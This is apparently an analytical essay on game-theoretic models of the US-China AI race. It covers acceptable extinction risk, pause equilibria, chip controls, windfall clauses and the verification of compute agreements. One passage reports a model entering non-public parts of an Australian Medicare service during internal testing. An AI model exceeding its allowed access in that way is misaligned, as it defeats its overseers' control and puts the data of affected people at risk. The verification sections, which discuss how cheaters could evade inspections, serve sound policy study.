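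A poorer country would accept more risk, because extra consumption is worth more to its people, so two governments could disagree about whether to stop even if they agreed on every fact about AI. By Jones's formulas with γ = 2, a country with half of American consumption has a v of 2.5. Even at δ = 2%, it should use the technology for over five years and accept a total risk of about 10%.

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble when society adopts AI. The table gives the highest extinction risk a planner should accept. In the last two columns, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

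| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption | Growth of 10% a year, longer lives | Unlimited consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When well-being has a ceiling, even unlimited consumption justifies little risk. Longer lives justify far more, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds the same division in another growth model. When the curvature of utility is above 1, a planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth, but at 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and the amount depends heavily on growth.

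Giving more weight to the future can favour either more caution or less. Jones lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%. With γ = 2 and unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. In Bostrom's model, discounting the future usually favours a later launch because it reduces the value of centuries of extra life. Discounting can favour an earlier launch if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

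Jones's cutoffs come from comparing adopting AI with never adopting it, so a high cutoff is not in itself an argument for racing. He acknowledges that waiting may be best while the risk is still falling. Suppose a ten-year pause would lower the risk from 15% to 5%. At Jones's death rate of 1% a year, about a tenth of the people now alive would die during the pause and miss the benefits. For people now alive, this loss roughly cancels the 10-point drop in risk, but anyone who gives much weight to future generations would choose the pause.

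### Whether an enormous loss settles everything

Critics can object that extinction, once it includes the loss of all future generations, outweighs every other term. In the doom formula from LessWrong, if doom is a million times as bad as winning is good, a one-in-a-million risk makes restraint the best reply to restraint. The evidence about AI then hardly matters, and the same reasoning would forbid any technology that might conceivably end the human race. Similarly, in Jones's second model, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate approaches zero, even in exchange for unlimited consumption, provided that AI doesn't lengthen lives.

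One reply is that the case for restraint doesn't depend on such numbers. Roussel and colleagues' threshold is only 1.59, and Jones justifies large spending on safety while counting only people alive today.

Treating extinction as an enormous loss also doesn't always favour restraint. It makes everything except the total chance of extinction negligible. The same reasoning would therefore count against a halt that raised this chance even slightly, for example by making it more likely that a careless developer would build superintelligence later or that some other disaster would come first.

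Entering a larger loss in a model also does not change what governments do. A prediction about Washington or Beijing has to use the losses that their leaders actually consider, even if a philosopher would count trillions of future people. The objection is therefore strong against deriving a policy for humanity from a nearly infinite loss. It is much weaker against the claim that self-interested states could keep a moratorium, because that claim rests on ordinary losses to the states themselves.

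### Where the probabilities come from

The 15% used by Roussel and colleagues is their own judgement, based on two surveys. The newer one, led by Katja Grace, covered more than 2,700 AI researchers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Roussel and colleagues put the median forecast for extinction itself at around 5%. The older survey, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

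Jones uses the same survey by Grace and her colleagues and reports medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and means above 10%. The means are higher because some researchers gave very high estimates. Grace's team released the results in 2024, so the answers don't reflect what researchers have learned since.

Gan's high case of 75% comes from the AI Futures Project and matches the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's figure for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The low case of 25% is Samotsvety Forecasting's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Gan considers this estimate cautious because a full-speed race should be more dangerous than the average future.

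These estimates measure different things, and none measures how much risk racing adds compared with restraint, which is the input the models need. A higher risk doesn't simply favour restraint. In Roussel and colleagues' model, when states are evenly matched and the winner takes all, the thresholds change as follows.

| Risk from racing | C needed for a stable mutual pause | C needed to pause against a racer |
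|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 15.8 |

Higher risk makes a mutual pause easier to keep but makes it harder for a state to pause alone. Racers in the model gain speed by accepting risk, so a more reckless rival is also more likely to win.

### When players disagree about the danger

Roussel and colleagues distinguish the risk that governments perceive, which guides their actions, from the actual risk, which determines what happens to them. However, they give both states in their model the same C and leave differing beliefs to future work.

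Their formulas still show what could happen when states value C differently. Suppose two evenly matched states, one sceptical and one worried, face a 15% risk from racing. The sceptical state puts C at 1 and the worried state puts it at 10. The first will race and the second will pause, each regardless of what the other does. The sceptical state then wins 82% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is about 12%. If the worried state had put C at 3, it would have raced too, and the sceptical state's chance of winning would have fallen to 50%. A state that wants its rival to pause therefore benefits from the rival's fear, and a frightened government has a reason to hide its fear. In a coordination game, however, hiding fear is a mistake, because each state needs to convince the other that it prefers restraint.

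With more players, the least worried one may set the level of danger for all. Suppose the true risk is 15%, and each of five labs would race only if it thought the risk was below 10%. If each lab has an independent one-in-five chance of estimating it below 10%, the chance that at least one of them races is 67%. More warnings from labs that are already worried would do little to lower that figure. It would fall only if the labs inclined to underestimate the risk saw evidence they found convincing.

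## How much arriving first is worth

Governments that agree about the danger of AGI may still disagree about how much they would gain by building it first. A country has more reason to race if the first AGI would give its owner a lasting lead, if the loser would suffer rather than share the gains, and if going faster would greatly improve the country's chance of arriving first. Modellers tend to combine these factors. The RAND model includes all three in its value of speed. Roussel and colleagues keep the chance of winning separate, but their winner's advantage, W, combines hostility between the states, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and how quickly the winner could turn its lead into military power.

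The table uses the earlier example of two evenly matched states, where C is the harm from losing control. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 gives the loser of a safe race 30% of the winner's payoff instead of nothing.

| W | Chance of winning for a state that races alone | C needed for a stable mutual pause | C needed to pause against a racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 82% | 0.81 | 5.91 |
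| 1 | 68% | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 68% | 0.23 | 1.22 |

Lowering W to 0.7 roughly halves the C needed for a mutual pause. Making speed less useful has about the same effect on a mutual pause, and a much larger effect on a state whose rival is racing. If W falls below about 0.39, a mutual pause is stable even when speed is as useful as in the first row and a state thinks losing control would be no worse than getting nothing.

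### Why a lead might be decisive

The largest possible prize is what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority to dominate the world. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for expecting one before they criticise it. On this argument, AGI could automate most or all labour, and large groups of AGI systems could speed up science and economic growth. The country that controlled these systems would then turn its wealth and technology into military power.

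To dominate a nuclear power, though, a country would have to be able to disarm it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might make this possible. Better intelligence could reveal the positions of missiles and submarines, and autonomous weapons could destroy command centres or the nuclear weapons themselves before anyone could respond. A government that believed a rival could do this, even wrongly, might launch its missiles at the first ambiguous warning.

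The case for a decisive lead is strongest if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose one country reaches every level of capability exactly six months before its rival. The first level takes six months, so the leader starts one level ahead. If each level takes 20% less time than the one before, the leader is nearly five levels ahead when it completes the tenth. If each level takes 20% more time, its lead at that point has shrunk to about a fifth of a level.

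### Why the lead might not last

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would be decisive. For example, an AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country whose best system was at level 15, but not one that had reached level 29. A decisive advantage would therefore require a large lead. They cite work by Miles Brundage and a co-author suggesting that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. They concede that AI systems might find ever more efficient algorithms, which could outweigh the diminishing returns.

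Even a large lead in software would take time to become military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought AI advances were unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. On this view, a country's strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast AI could help build them.

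A country that is behind can also act to close the gap. It might steal the leader's AI model. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 can withstand the best-resourced states. The country might also sabotage the leader's data centres, or it could keep developing its own AI after losing the race. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model ends when one state develops superintelligence, although the other might still develop its own.

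Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country can use AI to dominate others only if it controls that AI. Very rapid self-improvement would widen the leader's margin but also make a loss of control more likely, so the leader might create a decisive system that no country controls. Even if the technical problem of alignment were solved, a small group could misuse the system, or competitive pressure could lead people to gradually hand over power to AI.

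In the notation used earlier, advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. To summarise their argument, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower P to 1 because a race is dangerous, and T to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, since a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not.

The margin is thin because, with these payoffs, racing is never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races. A government with any doubt about its rival would therefore race. The paper warns against relying on the exact numbers, and the table probably overstates the payoff from racing alone, because it subtracts the danger only when both countries race. If one country racing alone also took a point from each country, T would be 2 and S would be −1. This would make it a coordination game, in which a government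 should hold back if it was more than two-thirds confident that its rival would too.

### What the gap between American and Chinese models shows

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023. On its index of capabilities, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

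Other measures make the gap look much smaller. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported a 2.7% performance difference between the two countries' best models, based on Stanford's AI Index. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. These figures are compatible with a lag of several months, because a difference in scores does not show how long the leader took to gain the last few points.

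The answer also depends on the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks, which matter more for a military advantage. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, and probably six. He wrote that this was fewer months than before, but that more now happens in each month.

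If he is right, the lag measured in months could shrink while the difference in capability grew, as in the example of a leader whose progress accelerates. The record since 2023 shows that no country has pulled away, but it cannot show what would happen once AI did most of the research. Comparisons of released models also leave out anything the labs have not released.

Evidence on that acceleration would have to come from inside the labs and would be hard to interpret. If a lab was short of computing power for experiments, AI could do most of its programming without speeding up its research much. If AI did greatly speed up one lab's research, rivals could expect the same benefit when their own models reached that level. The lab would gain a lasting lead only if each advance made the next one easier and its rivals could not copy the results.

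At present, the loser shares many of the gains. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and Epoch AI finds that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by only four months on average since January 2026. This suggests that W is below 1 for today's AI. It is weak evidence about superintelligence, because a developer that expected its system to be decisive would have good reason not to share it.

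### What chip controls show

The United States both loosened and tightened its policy on chips in 2026. In January, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), eased the review of licences for selling some chips to China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). A stricter rule took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) says it is meant to prevent companies from getting around the existing limits by remotely using American chips in data centres in other countries.

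The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips meant for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires a licence to export such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might divert them. Customers with American headquarters are exempt from this second requirement.

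Chinese developers have also relied on distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that the developers were using increasingly sophisticated distillation methods to offset the chip shortage. American labs have responded with safeguards.

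Both kinds of restriction seem to be slowing Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but safeguards against distillation helped delay it, and the new rule could push the release into 2027.

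These reports suggest the leader can influence how closely others follow. But a longer wait between one company's releases does not lengthen the national gap by the same amount, and the rule is only a few weeks old. Developers may also find ways to do as well with fewer resources. Z.AI says a new design allows its GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to match models about three times its size.

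A follower that distils the leader's models will tend to slow down when the leader does, so the leader risks less by pausing than it would against an independent rival. The leader also gains less by racing, unless it keeps its best models to itself. If a lab used an unreleased model to build its next one, rivals could not distil that model, though they might still try to steal it.

### Sharing the prize

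An older version of Tan's idea of sharing the prize applies to companies. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies promise to donate a large share of any extreme profits to good causes, so that the benefits of AI are spread fairly. In the 2021 report *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack ask whether the promise would also make the race safer.

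The report adds the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which e is the enmity between firms. The winner donates a share τ of the prize, and d measures how bad a firm considers the donation on the same scale, where 1 is as bad as a disaster. The firms then behave as if their enmity were only

e(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

Because the winner keeps less, firms have less to lose by coming second and are more willing to spend time on safety. This works as long as they prefer the donation to a disaster (d below 1). With d = 0.3, the table applies the report's formulas to its main example, in which two firms compete with e = 0.5, a maximum capability of 2 and full knowledge of each other's capabilities.

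| Share of the prize pledged | Risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 14% | 0.62 |
| All | 0% | 0.70 |

Both firms do better by promising to give everything away, because the clause removes the risk of a disaster that would leave them with nothing. If they valued the donation less, with d at 0.6, a full pledge would still make the race safe, but each firm's expected payoff would be only 0.40, so it would refuse to sign. The break-even value of d is about 0.42.

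Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the risk without a clause is 45%, and the break-even value of d rises to 0.67. That is higher than e, so firms would sign even if they preferred a rival keeping the prize to the winner donating it.

Each firm would also like the others to sign while it stays out. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined.

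Making the winner pay is the harder problem. Bova and colleagues argue that firms would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead, because a clause negotiated at that stage could often benefit everyone. But this doesn't show that firms would want to keep a clause they had already signed. A leader with a comfortable margin can be careful without the clause, so the clause costs it money without making it safer. By the report's formulas, a leader that had pledged everything would prefer no clause in about 68% of races in the two-firm example.

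A smaller pledge, set after the firms know their positions, would be easier to keep. Suppose the leader would otherwise accept a 40% risk of disaster. With d at 0.3, pledging 49% of the prize would be enough to make full safety its best choice, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.60 to 0.85. The firms would still need someone to enforce the agreement, and Bova and colleagues note that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings.

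They leave a cross-border version to future research. Sharing economic benefits between states would divide only part of the prize. Suppose that, in Roussel and colleagues' example with W = 1, 40% of the winner's gain is wealth and 60% is security and power over its rival. If the states agreed to split the wealth equally, the winner would get 0.8 and the loser 0.2. The C needed for a stable mutual pause would fall from 1.59 to about 0.75, and the C needed for a state to pause while its rival races would fall from 8.86 to about 5.1.

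The loser would still have to live with a much stronger rival. The winner could reduce this advantage only by giving up some of its power, for instance by placing the system under joint control. Giving the loser its own copy would restore the balance more directly, but a second government could then misuse the system or lose control of it.

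## Whether restraint can be observed and promised

A smaller prize or a greater fear of catastrophe can make mutual restraint stable, but in most of these models mutual racing remains stable too. The outcome then depends on what each country expects the other to do, and on whether anything can justify that expectation.

### How confident a country has to be

In the one-shot RAND model, racing is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) whatever the rival does, but it adds the shared cost c only if the rival restrains. If q is the chance that the rival restrains, restraint is the best choice when

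q ≥ (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c.

In the earlier example, a country therefore has to be 80% confident when c is 20 and 10% confident when c is 160. These percentages come from the model and are not estimates for the United States or China. Both countries have to reach the threshold, and each has to believe that the other has reached it. A government willing to hold back will still race if it thinks its rival distrusts it enough to race.

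A promise to restrain does little to raise q, because a country that plans to race would make the same promise. When c is 20, such a country gets 56 if its rival restrains and 40 if its rival races, so it gains if the promise persuades its rival to restrain. An offer to admit inspectors is more informative, because a country with something to hide is less likely to make it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival means to restrain. If rivals that mean to restrain always make the offer and rivals that plan to race make it a quarter of the time, an offer raises that estimate to 80%.

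Inspection also reduces the confidence a country needs in its rival's restraint. Suppose inspection catches a racing rival with probability m, early enough for the country to speed up and race on level terms. When c is 20, the threshold falls from 80% to 67% if m is 0.5, and to 29% if m is 0.9. When c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma without inspection, because a country gets 66 by cheating and 60 by restraining. But a cheat whose rival responds in time gets only 50, so cheating yields less on average than restraint once m exceeds 37.5%. Timely detection can therefore create a stable agreement where none existed, even when detection is far from certain.

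### When knowing more raises the risk

Evidence that a rival is keeping to a limit favours restraint, but evidence of the rival's capabilities may not. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) solve for the safety choices that states make under different information about national capabilities. Their central question, according to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), is how the risk depends on uncertainty and on how decisive the race is.

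Even in Armstrong and colleagues' simpler model, making capabilities public can raise or lower the risk of a race, though it usually raises it. By the model's formulas, if two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, each chooses a safety level of μ/(2e), where μ is the highest possible capability. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e. When these levels fall short of full safety, publicity therefore reduces the risk if the lead is more than μ/2 and increases it if the lead is smaller. The lead between two randomly chosen teams exceeds μ/2 only a quarter of the time.

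Rivals a few months apart in AI development could make their race more dangerous by exchanging only test scores. A leader that learned how small its lead was might cut its precautions. Proof that the follower had stopped would instead give the leader a reason to slow down.

### Racing in secret

The pacing equilibrium in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* depends on each firm seeing immediately when its rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model by assuming that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag, until the firm deploys them. A firm that cheats can then race for the whole lag before its rival responds. If safety advances at speed g and full speed is 1, the cheating firm gains a lead of (1 − g) times the lag. Its rival can never close that lead because neither firm can exceed full speed.

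In the earlier example, firms can sustain pacing at every lag if the hazard is 5% a year or more, and at no lag if it is below 2.5%. Between those values, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough.

By the paper's formulas, pacing survives a lag of up to 11 years if the hazard is a constant 4%, about three years if it is 3%, and six months if it is 2.6%. These limits are long because profits grow slowly in the example. If profits responded ten times as strongly to progress, and the hazard and discount rate were also ten times as high, every limit would be a tenth as long, so the three-year limit would become about three and a half months.

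Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. To shorten the lag, they suggest placing an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, inside each lab. The access Amodei offered to evaluators could serve this purpose, although a lab cannot see what its rivals are doing just by being open itself.

Recent experience suggests that hidden models can do harm before firms deploy them, contrary to the extension's assumption. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. If internal models are dangerous too, secret racing is less attractive to the cheat, but everyone else faces the danger before they know about it.

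Monitoring matters even more if firms cannot restart after stopping. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, firms facing a high enough risk want to stop only if their rivals stop. When firms observe each other imperfectly, the game becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other will stop first.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors can enforce a limit only if it refers to something they can observe. Ideally, states might allow a new system only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the science of AI safety as too undeveloped for that and instead uses a limit on the computing power that goes into a model's initial training.

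Chips and data centres are easier to inspect than ideas. As Gan describes it, the verified pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would have each country declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited clusters.

Counting a country's chips shows how much computing it could do, but not what the chips are being used for. A cluster that serves customers during the day could train a forbidden model at night. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 mechanisms for checking the models, data and code used in large-scale development and deployment. It groups them into six layers, each of which covers the whole task. One idea is to attach analogue sensors to chips to measure how much computing they do. Testing only the products that companies sell would miss systems that a state used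 secretly for cyberattacks or unsafe research.

With several layers, one can catch a violation that another misses. If each of six layers independently had a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 88% chance. But an undeclared data centre might escape all six at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that a regime is only as robust as the weakest part of its coverage, because a violator can choose where to cheat.

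A limit on training compute would become less effective over time, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same chips. Inspectors would have to lower the limit as methods improved, or find a way to restrict the research itself, which is much harder to observe.

Many of the tools also need more work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for tamper-proof hardware that protects secrets, and for exercises in which experts try to evade a proposed regime. The 2025 work on six layers still lists open research problems. Verification also requires political commitment, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes without explaining how to get it. Inspectors could probably verify a limit on very large, declared training runs sooner than a ban on all dangerous research.

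### How long an agreement could last

Finding a violation helps only if there is still time to respond. Gan notes that an American assessment of the START nuclear treaty separated three tasks: collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered, and having timely countermeasures. *Agreements Have a Clock* models all three in an agreement between two countries to pause capability research while continuing safety research.

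The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, and those 12 months are the leader's response window.

In the notation of the earlier payoff table, Gan's example has R = 2.5, T = 3.2, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If a country discovers cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Deterrence therefore requires a chance of timely detection of at least

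(T − R) / (T − P) = 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%.

Suppose monitoring produces evidence of cheating at a rate of f per month, and the response window lasts w months. The chance of timely detection is 1 − e^(−fw), so a shorter window requires a higher f to keep the same chance. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27f, and neither country will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from a pause rather than a race. This limits f, so the window has to be at least 6.9 months.

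The window shrinks during the pause even though neither country's AI improves. Computing power keeps growing, doubling every six months in Gan's calibration, so the later a country starts cheating, the faster it can advance.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
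| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. That date depends heavily on the terms of the agreement and on the technology:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
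| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

The last change works because it makes the pause itself safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. A close race makes a pause harder to secure. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the original cost the two countries would never agree to pause.

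Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years. In Gan's model, a freeze on computing power would keep the follower's catch-up time from shrinking. This supports Forethought's preference for banning new computing power first. Gan also suggests tightening detection standards over time and scheduling the restart earlier.

An agreement can have enough monitoring to deter cheating and still be unsafe. At the 32% threshold, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. The agreement therefore relies on governments being rational and correctly informed about their own interests.

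The pause also relies on the threat to restart the race. The example gives a race a 40% risk of catastrophe, but in Gan's scenario for calculating catch-up times, an immediate race carries an 80% risk. At that risk, a leader that discovered cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat would not be credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and the agreement is worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Under these assumptions, the pause would most need another safeguard at the start.

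Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. Yet even if the follower cheated from the first month and met no response, the leader would restart on schedule after 36 months and still be first to surpass human experts, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead would matter only if the follower could use it in the meantime. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium throughout.

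### The cost of letting rivals look

Gan considers the resources that monitoring uses, but inspections can also expose secrets. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency that assures a rival of a state's compliance can also threaten that state's security. An inspector who confirms that a data centre is following the rules may also learn how to copy its methods or sabotage it.

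Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI makes this trade-off especially severe. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are closely integrated and often do the same things, whereas nuclear technology has visible infrastructure and fairly narrow uses. Inspectors monitoring military AI would therefore have to see both military and commercial secrets.

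To include the security lost through inspections in Gan's example, we can subtract it from the 1.5 that each country gains by cooperating. If each country lost 0.5, only 1.0 would remain to cover monitoring, and the agreement would last less than six months instead of almost 19. If each lost more than about 0.64, the countries would never sign. Technology that proved a cluster was following the rules without revealing its code would therefore make agreements last longer, even if it caught no more cheating than an ordinary inspection.

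Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. This could reduce the need to search civilian systems for hidden weapons. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to government contracts. But the cartel wouldn't limit the pace of civilian development, and a civilian project could still produce a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

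### Promises that power can undo

Verification shows whether a country is keeping its promise today, but not whether it will want to keep it after the balance of power has changed. A country that expects to be weaker later may race now, because nothing would force its stronger rival to honour the old terms.

In Gan's example, a small change in the countries' prospects could end a pause. The example assumes that each country would get half of the control over the future if they raced, and that a pause preserves this division. If the leader's share rose to 55%, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat. The last month in which cooperation is worthwhile would fall from 18.9 to 10.8. A pause that had worked for a year could therefore collapse because the leader's prospects had improved by five percentage points, even if neither country had broken a rule.

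Short agreements limit how much either side has to trust the other. A country bound for only six months has little to fear from a rival that would need 12 months to overtake it. Renewing the agreement is harder because, by month 24, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months, which is less than even a six-month extension. Gan does not model a series of renewals, which might make cooperation easier by giving each side more to lose, or harder by giving each side regular chances to demand better terms.

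Restraint would be more durable if it did not depend on later promises. Two states could exchange benefits at the start, or build limits into hardware that neither could quickly replace. The threat of sabotage can also make later promises unnecessary, but only while both states can still carry it out.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

After the leaders of China and the United States met in May 2026, China announced a bilateral dialogue on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the United States had issued no similar statement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents in September, after a three-day summit in Washington. They planned talks for November.

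Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

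On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the United States and China to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned testing, according to EconoTimes. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the plans included no commitment to slow AI development.

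Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. But he also said that this had "nothing to do with competition", and that in his view American labs needed to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It would be hard to check because an observer outside the chain of command cannot easily tell whether a person or a program approved a strike.

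None of this gives either country evidence that the other is restraining itself. In the RAND model, the dialogue and the channel leave q almost unchanged, because the two governments have not agreed on a limit and have no inspectors to check one. A government that intended to race could take part in both without slowing down.

The channel could still make a war less likely. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, warns that without shared criteria for giving notice, one country could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack. A prompt warning might prevent that if the recipient believed it.

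Exchanging testing methods could do more for restraint in the long run, since one sceptical government can be enough to keep both racing. If American and Chinese evaluators ran the same tests and found the same dangerous behaviour, their governments might reach similar estimates of c. They would also have a common measure for a future limit. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation might start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

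## Whether states and labs behave as the models assume

A government that wants to keep an agreement still needs support at home. Most models of relations between states leave this out. Root has only two primary actors, and Roussel and colleagues give each state one set of preferences about its survival, prosperity and international position. They acknowledge that real policy comes from many people inside each country, who play "nested games". The models also assume that players work out their best reply and choose it. Researchers have begun to test this assumption with volunteers, language models and policy experts.

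### One country, many players

The four-year American election cycle is one nested game. In the RAND example with c at 20, a country gets 60 from mutual restraint and 56 from racing alone, so it will hold back if its rival does. If a president expects half of the harm to come after leaving office and ignores that half, racing alone seems to be worth 66, and one such leader is enough to prevent a mutual pause. But if the president also ignores half of the prize, the value of speed falls from 16 to 8, which is less than the remaining harm of 10, so a mutual pause is still possible. Short terms of office therefore favour racing only if leaders expect the benefits to arrive sooner than the harm.

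Elections could also favour restraint. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, conducted the poll. The result doesn't show how many of those opposed would change their vote over the issue.

Companies also have their own aims and may not obey their government. With c at 20, a government has to be 80% confident that its rival will hold back. Suppose the rival country has four leading labs, and each has an independent 90% chance of obeying its government's limit. The chance that all four obey is only 66%, which falls short of the required 80% even if the rival government is sincere.

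Treating a country as one player can also lead analysts to misread evidence about its intentions. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute used Alibaba as an example in its case against a moratorium, because the company's chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The announcement is good evidence of what Alibaba wants, but not of whether Beijing would let the company continue under an agreement.

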